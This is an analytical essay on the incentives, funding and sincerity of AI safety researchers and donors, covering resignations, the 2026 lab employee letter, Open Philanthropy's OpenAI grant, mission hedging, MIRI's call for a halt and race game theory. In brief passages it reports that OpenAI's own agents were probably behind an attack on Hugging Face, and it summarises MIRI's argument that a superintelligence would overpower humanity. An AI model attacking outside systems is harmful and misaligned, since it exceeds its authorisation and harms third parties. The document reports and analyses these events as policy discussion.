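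This helps explain Coxon's doubts at Stanford. He said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back one day. His old work on pre-training was like Clara's job, and leaving it lowers the risk at least a little on any of these figures. But he wondered whether he should have moved into a job like Anna's instead.

One downside of Christiano's joining is that he will do less for the government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will keep his advisory post at the federal testing centre but take no part there in anything to do with OpenAI or in any model evaluations. Someone else will have to do that work, perhaps less well. Joining the committee is probably still worthwhile if he persuades the other members even once to use their powers when they otherwise would not have.

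### What the sum leaves out

These calculations assume that three years in the job won't change Anna's views. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can count on this, because people absorb the views of those around them. He had published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. He also agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for public writing about his work there. But he would not promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues', because his colleagues might be right. That is reasonable, but if his opinions did change, neither he nor anyone else could easily tell whether the cause was good arguments or his colleagues' influence.

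A critic of Christiano's appointment wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with low integrity. Christiano had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, the kind Kokotajlo refused to sign, and did not discuss this publicly until commenters asked him in 2026. One of them took his silence as a bad sign for his willingness to blow the whistle. After Christiano explained himself at length, a commenter who had shared the concern found his reply pretty reasonable. Other readers noticed that he now wrote more softly because he was a director. One argued that this could be a fair division of labour, in which some people give up speaking freely in public to gain influence while others stay independent.

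Money is another source of bias. An employee with $5 million in shares who recommends delaying a model loses $1 million if the delay cuts the share price by a fifth. Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now, partly because he would like to donate some of the money and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family. He says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. Anthropic seems to worry about this too. According to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. However, applicants who want the job have a reason to say they would accept the loss, whether or not they would.

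A respected employee also improves the company's reputation. Carlsmith wrote his long post partly to prevent this, and Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. But far more people will hear that they joined than will read their reservations. In its announcement, the Foundation praised Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, but left out his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track.

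The sum can also mislead people about what they could do together. Suppose a company can replace 50 researchers a year without slowing down. If 40 leave during the year, each can truthfully say that leaving changed nothing. If 300 leave in the same month, the company's next model may be late. On the invented figures used earlier for Amodei's essay, delaying the arrival of dangerous AI by a month saves 67 million expected lives, or more than 220,000 for each of the 300. They would save far fewer, perhaps none, if the company's rivals carried on at full speed or hired them.

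OpenAI's staff have shown how much power they have when they act together. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. They were defending their chief executive, but also a planned sale of employee shares that his dismissal had put in doubt. Nobody knows whether as many would threaten to leave over a danger created by the work that makes their shares valuable. Coxon thinks managers fear a mass exodus, and said at Stanford that the laboratories give "lip service to slowing down" to prevent one.

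The effect of resignations would also depend on who left. Losing the best pre-training researchers would slow the work down, but if only the most worried employees resigned, the company would lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous training run and keep those who would carry it out. Joining also has collective effects. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the safety movement's talent, which leaves governments and non-profits short and exposes the whole movement to one company's mistakes. He joined anyway because he thought he could do his particular job much better there.

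### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter let employees act together without resigning. It came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. It said that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the American government to back international work on the tools and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

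The letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, with someone outside the companies checking that everyone complied, but did not want a pause now (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison wrote about it. Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, printed a rough count of the share of each company's staff who had signed on the first day, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn:

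| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The low shares do not show that the other employees disagreed, since many of them work in sales or administration and the letter was only hours old. Signing also did not require much courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the text. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names, perhaps because they feared their managers or just attention from strangers.

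People who build AI because they think somebody else would build it anyway ought to want roughly what the letter asks for. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Though odd for someone in his job, this wish is consistent with doing it if he expects rivals to find the same improvements.

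Nate Soares said the letter downplayed the risk. It opened by saying that AI could bring about a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He considered this a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the risk of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and experts who put it above 90%. thezvi thought the letter was excellent and agreed that this sentence was weak, but believed that far fewer people would have signed a blunter version. The vague wording makes the letter less useful as evidence of what its signatories believe, since people with a p(doom) anywhere from 1% to 90% could have signed it.

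The letter did give politicians something to cite. Within a week, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in a statement that called for clear, mandatory rules, which the letter had not asked for.

### Does sacrifice make a warning more believable?

Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within two days. Axios pointed out that other researchers had resigned over safety after years in the industry, presumably with vested shares, while Coxon left with no vested Anthropic shares. That contrast probably helped the story spread, but views do not show whether anyone believed him. His resignation resembles older cases, such as Joseph Rotblat's departure from the atomic bomb project in 1944.

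The best experiments on this question are about climate change. In two large online surveys, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked participants to read about a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy (*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*, 2016). Different participants read different accounts of the researcher's own flying and home energy use. They found researchers with large carbon footprints much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice.

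In 2019 the same three researchers found that a communicator's footprint also affected support for the public policies they recommended. This finding is closer to the situation of AI researchers, who mostly ask for laws and seldom tell people to stop using chatbots. In another experiment in that paper, communicators who cut their footprints recovered much of the credibility they had lost. If this also holds for AI, Coxon's pledge may have repaired some of the damage he did at Stanford. But he made the pledge after public ridicule and has not yet reported giving any money away.

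In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a programme in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. It covered 58 American towns with a total of 1.4 million residents. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not.

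Volunteers who buy panels may also be more enthusiastic or have richer neighbours, and the field data alone cannot rule out that this explains their success. Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran three survey experiments, with 1,805 participants in total, that randomly assigned people to read about an organiser who either had or had not installed panels. The organiser with panels was again more persuasive, apparently because participants thought this organiser really believed in solar power.

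Neither group studied AI, and nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI researchers. It would be easy to run one in which participants all read the same warning, are told at random that its author had given up shares, resigned but kept them, or stayed in the job, and then say how far they believe it and which laws they would support. The results might differ from those on climate, because most readers could never do what a resigning researcher does, whereas someone who buys solar panels is doing what he asks of his neighbours. A researcher who resigns also loses access to new models, so readers might find her more sincere than a colleague who stayed but less well informed.

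Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $1.7 million is strong evidence that he believed his 70% estimate, but very weak evidence that the estimate was correct, since people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

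## Funders whose money comes from AI companies

Kokotajlo was ready to lose his shares in an AI company. Other people who fear AI have bought such shares and use the profits to pay for safety work. Anthropic's founders have promised to give most of theirs away. These donors could soon supply much of the money for studying the risks of AI, campaigning about them and investigating AI companies. Critics mostly accept that the donors are sincere, but suspect that owning the shares distorts their judgement about what to fund.

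### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then still a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the money would fund. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on the risks.

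Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Paul Christiano and her brother Dario. Christiano and Dario Amodei were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable laboratories largely on the advice of its technical advisers, so two of the people advising on the choice worked for one of the candidates.

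Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting an endorsement from people known to care about safety instead. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years for Yudkowsky's institute, an eighth of what OpenAI received.

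The grant probably mattered to OpenAI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. Its total spending was therefore roughly $32 million, and the grant would have covered almost a third of that. This weakens Hoffman's argument but strengthens the more serious objection that a charity worried about AI paid to speed it up. One defender of the grant, who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without it OpenAI would have raised money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019. A critic replied that AI research depends partly on luck, and that more money buys more attempts.

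Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife and her brother co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. If her seat counts as a result of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the partnership did give safety advocates a say in who ran the company. They lost that say within days because the staff sided with Altman.

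In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview recorded before the crisis, Patel asked Karnofsky about grants that do harm. Karnofsky conceded that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had made the world worse, and stressed the value of taking part in its early decisions. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but outsiders still can't tell whether it did.

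Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), he led the rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A critic could call this capture, though Karnofsky could defend it as the same strategy of working from the inside that he followed in 2017.

### Careful money

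Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune from Skype, was an early funder and director of DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, including money from Moskovitz. In April 2023 Tallinn explained his approach in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He told the podcaster Steve Hsu that he also wanted a voice inside the companies.

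By then Tallinn thought the approach had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published its pause letter, and none of the laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company's policy is not to sign petitions, although Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction the following month. Tallinn considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

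Tallinn's call for a cap is good evidence that he was sincere, because a cap would probably have reduced the value of his own Anthropic shares. His argument that his investment displaces other investors is weaker, because they still have their money and may put it into a less careful competitor.

Sam Bankman-Fried backed several efforts to reduce AI risk, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares. FTX collapsed in 2022 after he had defrauded its customers. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying those customers. Charities that had been counting on his grants received nothing from the sale.

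Tallinn now describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he believes Moskovitz follows roughly the same policy. His reasons are that well-known AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval, help with something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

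### Money that arrives when it is needed

Tallinn's last two reasons together make an argument sometimes called mission hedging, which is that a donor should hold assets that pay most in the futures where a donation does the most good. AI shares pay in a boom, unlike Cowen's put options, which would pay in a panic.

Suppose that 100 invested in AI shares becomes 400 if AI advances fast and stays at 100 if it doesn't, and that each outcome has a 50% chance. Money does three times as much good in the fast case, perhaps because there is more dangerous AI to study and less time to do it. If one unit of money does one unit of good in the slow case, the shares are worth

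0.5 × 400 × 3 + 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 650

On average the shares return 250. A safe asset that always returned 250 would be worth

0.5 × 250 × 3 + 0.5 × 250 × 1 = 500

AI shares do 30% more good for the same average return, entirely because they make the donor rich when money can do more good. This justifies holding them even for someone who expects AI to end badly.

The example leaves out what the company does with the donor's money. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on Nasdaq pays another shareholder, and helps the company only by slightly supporting its share price. Tallinn and Moskovitz gave the company cash to build models. If none of the 100 would have come from anyone else, the shares lose their advantage of 150 once each unit of capital does 1.5 units of harm. If other investors would have supplied 90 of the 100, each of the 10 extra units would have to do 15 units of harm to cancel that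 advantage. Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, but he concedes that having investors known for caring about safety may have helped it recruit.

It also assumes that owning the shares doesn't affect the donor's judgement. If owning them made his grants about 23% less useful, the 650 would fall to 500 and the advantage would be gone. He might overrate research that suits the company, or delay a grant to its opponents. Wei Dai avoided this problem by not investing, but he gave up a great deal of money that he could have donated.

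The donor must also be able to sell in time. Tallinn has admitted that his policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell. If he could sell nothing in the fast case, the shares would be worth only 50. Anthropic's listing has reduced this problem.

The assumption that money does three times as much good in the fast case could also be wrong. Research takes years, and there may be few good projects left to fund by the time the money arrives. If money did only half as much good in the fast case as in the slow one, the shares would be worth 150 and the safe asset 187.5, so the donor should sell.

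### After the listing

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract other donors. Berger wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of its 2025 giving came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. Most of the rest comes from Facebook wealth, so Coefficient is not yet mainly spending AI money.

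Future donors will be much more dependent on AI. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion and noted that the company has pledged 5% of its shares, on top of the 80% of their wealth that its seven founders have promised. Forbes estimated before the listing that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. If they still do, their pledges come to

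7 × 1.8% × 80% × $1.5 trillion ≈ $150 billion

and the company's pledge adds $75 billion. All of this is on paper, and a fall in the share price would shrink it.

*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving. This is a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Americans gave $617 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), so the increase would be about 6.5%.

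Much of this money will probably go to causes unrelated to AI. A campaign against factory farming raised $2.3 million, and its organisers held dinners for employees at OpenAI and other AI companies. In July 2026 Coefficient set aside $1 billion for global health charities recommended by GiveWell. But even 1% of Berger's $40 billion would give AI safety $400 million a year, nearly three times what Coefficient gave for technical safety research in 2025.

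The pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, though he expects the founders to follow through eventually. Until they donate, their pledges are weak evidence of sincerity. One AI safety researcher gave $129,000 in 2025, mostly to politicians who favour AI regulation. Because he gave more than he earned that year, his donations are, dollar for dollar, much stronger evidence of sincerity than a pledge.

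Even if the founders kept their pledges, they would still have an interest in the share price. A founder who plans to spend the money on himself can accept a 20% fall, but one who has promised it to charities that save lives may feel obliged to prevent it. A fall of that size would cost the founders' causes about $30 billion, or nearly thirty years of Coefficient's giving at its 2025 rate. Altruism could therefore make a founder more reluctant to slow the company down.

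### Research, lobbying and protest

Coefficient gave more than $140 million for technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. Political giving by Anthropic and its staff has been smaller. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, and Transformer counted $401,250 in employee donations to the campaigns of four candidates. The four include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Wiener and Bores want rules that would bind Anthropic but are not campaigning to shut it down.

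American law explains part of the difference. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, may not fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying, while individual donors are free to fund both. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant would, because Good Ventures is often badly placed to fund them. Coefficient was judging its own recommendations, but if the estimate is right, a rich employee of an AI company who worries about AI should look first at lobbying and campaigning.

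The law cannot fully explain funders' decisions about protest groups, because foundations are allowed to pay for the ordinary public education that these groups also do. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, called it reasonable to suspect that groups like hers would get little of the money from Anthropic's shares.

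Coefficient's other choices suggest a different motive. By early 2025 Good Ventures had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and work on whether computers can be conscious. None of those cuts obviously helps Anthropic. They look more like attempts to protect the foundation's reputation, which would also explain why it avoids protesters. The result for Elmore is the same either way. Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's donations at the time, so its concern for its reputation mattered a great deal.

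Tallinn is the best example of an AI investor who funds the industry's critics. He has given money to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the laboratories' plans. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project*, an entry in an unofficial database, lists about $2 million from him in 2025, including matching funds, for the group that Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI. He would be unlikely to fund either group if his main concern were the value of his Anthropic shares.

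Redwood Research is a less convincing counterexample. It has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. That is a fair warning about future donors, but Coefficient is still funded mostly by Facebook wealth. Donors with Anthropic shares also have no reason to protect OpenAI, so an equally damaging report about Anthropic would be better evidence that Redwood is independent of them.

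Anthropic's current policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that its employees could become major donors to the non-profits best suited to review it. He has also argued for helping companies to reduce risks in ways "that don't slow them down". Employees who agree with him will naturally prefer to fund research rather than protest. They may have held that view before they owned any shares, and it may be correct, so their donations alone cannot show whether money has influenced them. Grants to people who want Anthropic to stop would be better evidence that money has not influenced them.

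METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it has been stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large laboratories. If Anthropic's staff give as much as they have promised, METR's rule will put it at a disadvantage, because it will have to compete for researchers with groups that accepted the money.

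## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from private influence to a public call for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received an eighth as much from Open Philanthropy in 2017 as OpenAI did, now wants governments to stop OpenAI and every company like it. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral.

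### Changes of plan

Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned from building AI to making it safe. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent the years from 2006 to 2012 mainly gathering people who cared about existential risk. It then worked on the theory of how an ideal agent would reason, and in 2017 began research closer to engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that this newer research had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim".

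After ChatGPT came out, MIRI's warnings began to reach a wider audience. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* asking for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted governments to enforce it, if necessary with air strikes on illegal data centres. He had refused to sign that month's pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. The article was *TIME*'s most-read page for a week. When MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone present for their p(doom).

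MIRI made an international halt its main goal because, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked worse. This reasoning is sound for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, since a 2% chance of success is better than a 1% chance.

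One staff member dissented in the strategy update itself, and thought that MIRI was still better at research and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail at politics but succeed in putting people off technical work. The second prediction looks wrong so far, because Coefficient alone more than tripled its funding for technical safety research in 2025.

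These reversals are decent evidence of sincerity. MIRI gave up its founding project and later its main line of research, and publicly called each a mistake or a failure. People who wanted to get rich from AI also had better options. At the end of 2024 MIRI had reserves for about two years (MIRI, 2024), while the laboratories were paying researchers in shares that would make many of them millionaires. A cynic could still answer that MIRI has always found a new reason to exist, and that campaigning has made Yudkowsky and Soares far more famous than their mathematical research did.

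### What MIRI wants governments to do

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) put the institute's objective under the heading "Shut it Down". Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose what a system ends up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence would probably want something that had no place for people, would have uses for the resources people live on, and would win any conflict with them.

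Nearly all AI researchers would accept that companies grow these systems without fully understanding them, but many would dispute the claim that training cannot produce acceptable goals. That disagreement is largely why Hubinger says "more than 10%" while Yudkowsky expects near-certain extinction. The summary MIRI (2026) posted in May is milder than the book's title, calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

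In November 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using today's safe AI applications but halt development of more dangerous ones. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so OpenAI had exceeded the proposed limit roughly twentyfold by 2022.

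A limit on computing power would not last long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the limit would match GPT-4's after t years, where

3^t = 20, which gives t ≈ 2.7

The treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, which is harder to police than chips because inspectors can count chips, while a new training method can be short enough to send in an email. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it would be difficult to tell benign work from dangerous work.

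MIRI is vaguer about how the halt would end. It says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to become more intelligent first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to these smarter successors. Readers of the strategy update objected that this was many decades away, and that an uploaded person running at enormous speed might be dangerous too. A halt might be worthwhile even without a good plan for ending it, but it would have to last much longer than most politicians who support a pause probably imagine.

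By June 2026 MIRI was running a daily news service, AI StopWatch, that also covers jobs, robots and privacy. *Announcing* (2026) says MIRI hopes this wider coverage will make readers more willing to consider the long-term risks. The institute had also published an opinion piece in *The Hill* asking the American government to lead a global halt. Soares had taken part in a public debate hosted by the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed it by calling for a treaty banning superintelligence. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum on extinction and international cooperation, where he said Congress had not seriously discussed the threat.

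No government has adopted MIRI's treaty, but its fallback proposal has had more success. In the strategy update, MIRI proposed that if governments would not agree to a halt, they should at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to impose one later. In June 2026, as MIRI told its supporters, Anthropic came out in favour of being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, and the employees' July letter asked for help making that possible. MIRI's campaign may have contributed, but so did far more capable models and, by July, the attack on Hugging Face.

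### Why it took until 2023

MIRI judged in 2020 that its research had failed, but it spent more than two further years looking for another plan before asking the public to help stop AI. Most other safety advocates didn't campaign either. Scott Alexander compared them to environmentalists who go to the same parties as oil executives and sometimes become coal barons, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 post headed "Why Not Slow AI Progress?"

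He thought there were good reasons for this. The companies had hired safety researchers, funded them well and given them access to the newest models, and a campaign might end that. It might also turn ordinary AI researchers against safety, the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists as a hostile faction. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, feared that AI researchers would see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites".

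Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered these arguments that December in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She pointed out that AI researchers don't want to die either, and that many already considered the risk serious. She also objected to calling a campaign a betrayal of the companies, because that treats cooperation as one side building dangerous machines while the other keeps quiet.

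Later events mostly support her view of researchers. Hundreds of them signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and more than 1,300 laboratory employees have since signed a letter about slowing down. Both texts were mild, though, and neither asked anyone to stop work. Byrnes was closer to the truth about some executives and investors, who have put more than $100 million into opposing strict regulation.

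Another worry was that politicians who didn't understand AI would pass the wrong laws. Grace replied that ignorant regulation routinely slows things down unintentionally, and that people who only want delay don't need it to be well aimed. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* raised a stronger objection, that red tape might slow safety research even more than it slows AI. Neither possibility has been tested much in the United States, where Congress passed no binding safety rules for frontier models and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Before 2023, safety advocates feared that politicians would overreact, but inaction turned out to be the larger problem.

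### Would stopping have helped a worse company?

Alexander's main fear was that shaming AI companies would slow only those that cared about the criticism. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he thought, Facebook or China would build superintelligence a few years later and take less care. He made up the dates in this scenario, and conceded that a thirty-year delay might change his conclusion.

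Grace used a simple game to show that this argument depends heavily on the size of the risk. Two players each decide whether to build AI. Building costs 1. If anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which both lose 10. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. The average results for you are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
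| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Grace set p at 50%. If your rival holds back, building then gets you −1 and holding back gets you 0, so holding back is better. If your rival builds, building gets you −6 and holding back gets you −10, so building is better. At 20%, which is within Amodei's range, the same payoffs favour building in both cases, by 5 to 0 if your rival holds back and by −3 to −10 if your rival builds.

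But these payoffs make extinction no worse than losing an arms race. If extinction costs 100 instead, and p is still 20%, building alone gets you

−1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −13

so you should hold back if your rival will. If your rival is going to build anyway, you get −21 by building and −28 by holding back. Someone in this position should race against a determined rival but should badly want a treaty with them. That fits Pachocki's September essay rather well, and it makes a company's silence about treaties hard to explain.

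The game leaves out the extra risk from having a second builder and does not let players spend money on safety. Grace also tried a model that included safety spending. In one example, misaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spent nothing on safety. The best choice was still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because half of the safety work would help the rival. Grace warned that her models were probably not very good, and she used them only to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

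Nobody has stopped long enough to show whether Facebook (now Meta) or China would have overtaken the others. But Alexander's argument also assumed that friendly companies would use their lead to be careful. He mentioned that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, sometimes talked about slowing down near superintelligence. Anthropic, the company most committed to the idea, has since dropped its promise to pause when a competitor is close. I think this damages the case for protecting friendly companies more than anything that has happened in China.

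### The fear of looking foolish

*Making Sense of the Death Race* says that in 2015 anyone who seriously expected AI to destroy the world got puzzled looks, which many people fear more than death. Grace thought that by 2022 people were overestimating this problem. She had explained the danger to taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, who already had a long rant of her own about it. Strangers are often polite, so her anecdotes are weak evidence, but the surprise at MIRI a few months later was real. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, and the AI Safety Newsletter (2026) described AI safety as part of mainstream politics.

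A campaign in 2015 might have failed completely, because people had not yet talked to a machine that seemed to understand them. The institute's silence was much harder to defend by 2022, when GPT-3 had been on sale for two years.

Grace also noticed motives that people were less keen to admit. Some wanted AI to arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others disliked being on the same side as Luddites, or found building minds too interesting to oppose. She was struck that people who thought they might design a godlike machine of perfect goodness considered it deluded to try to coordinate large numbers of people.

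### Builders in the audience

While safety advocates avoided the public, their warnings reached people who could build AI. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held an annual conference with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, met Thiel through Yudkowsky and others around the institute, and got him to invest in DeepMind. Tallinn, who also backed DeepMind, had become worried about AI from reading Yudkowsky's essays.

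In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman is a reliable source on why he started OpenAI, but he had no direct part in DeepMind's funding.

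Anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world also tells ambitious people how powerful it would be. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They suspect that around 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by telling funders that AI was a threat to the world, and that the funders perhaps believed it more sincerely than he did.

Hassabis and Legg had already decided to start a company and might have found another investor within a year. MIRI is therefore responsible for the company starting some unknown number of months earlier, but by the reasoning in Amodei's September essay, even months matter a great deal. The risk that a warning will lead people to build AI also depends on the audience. In 2010 the institute was talking mainly to programmers and technology investors, who could respond that way, whereas today it talks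 mainly to voters and legislators, most of whom couldn't train a model.

### Ngo's criticism

Some people in the safety movement think that its quiet pursuit of influence has also made enemies. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called the movement "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He meant that its members kept doing things that increased their power, such as raising large sums, placing people in companies and governments, recruiting students and trying to decide what values AI should have. He did not mean that they were selfish.

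Ngo argued that outsiders resist people who accumulate power, whatever their stated reasons, because selfish people give good reasons too. He thought this resistance partly explained conspiratorial press coverage and the growth of an accelerationist movement defending open-source AI. He expected struggles over power to get worse as more people realised how valuable control over AI was. He recommended informing the public, caring more about whether officials were competent than whether they already feared AI, and giving up the belief that it was one's own job to ensure a good outcome.

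Readers pointed out that Ngo's employer was trying to become more powerful than any company in history, and that much of the behaviour he criticised was an attempt to stop it. Others said that people gain hardly any power by asking a government to regulate AI. Ngo answered that onlookers can't see motives and will resist anyway. Some also doubted that accelerationists needed provoking, since people who want AI as fast as possible will oppose any rule that slows it down. Ngo thought that attacks on open-source AI had helped turn a loose group of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised force.

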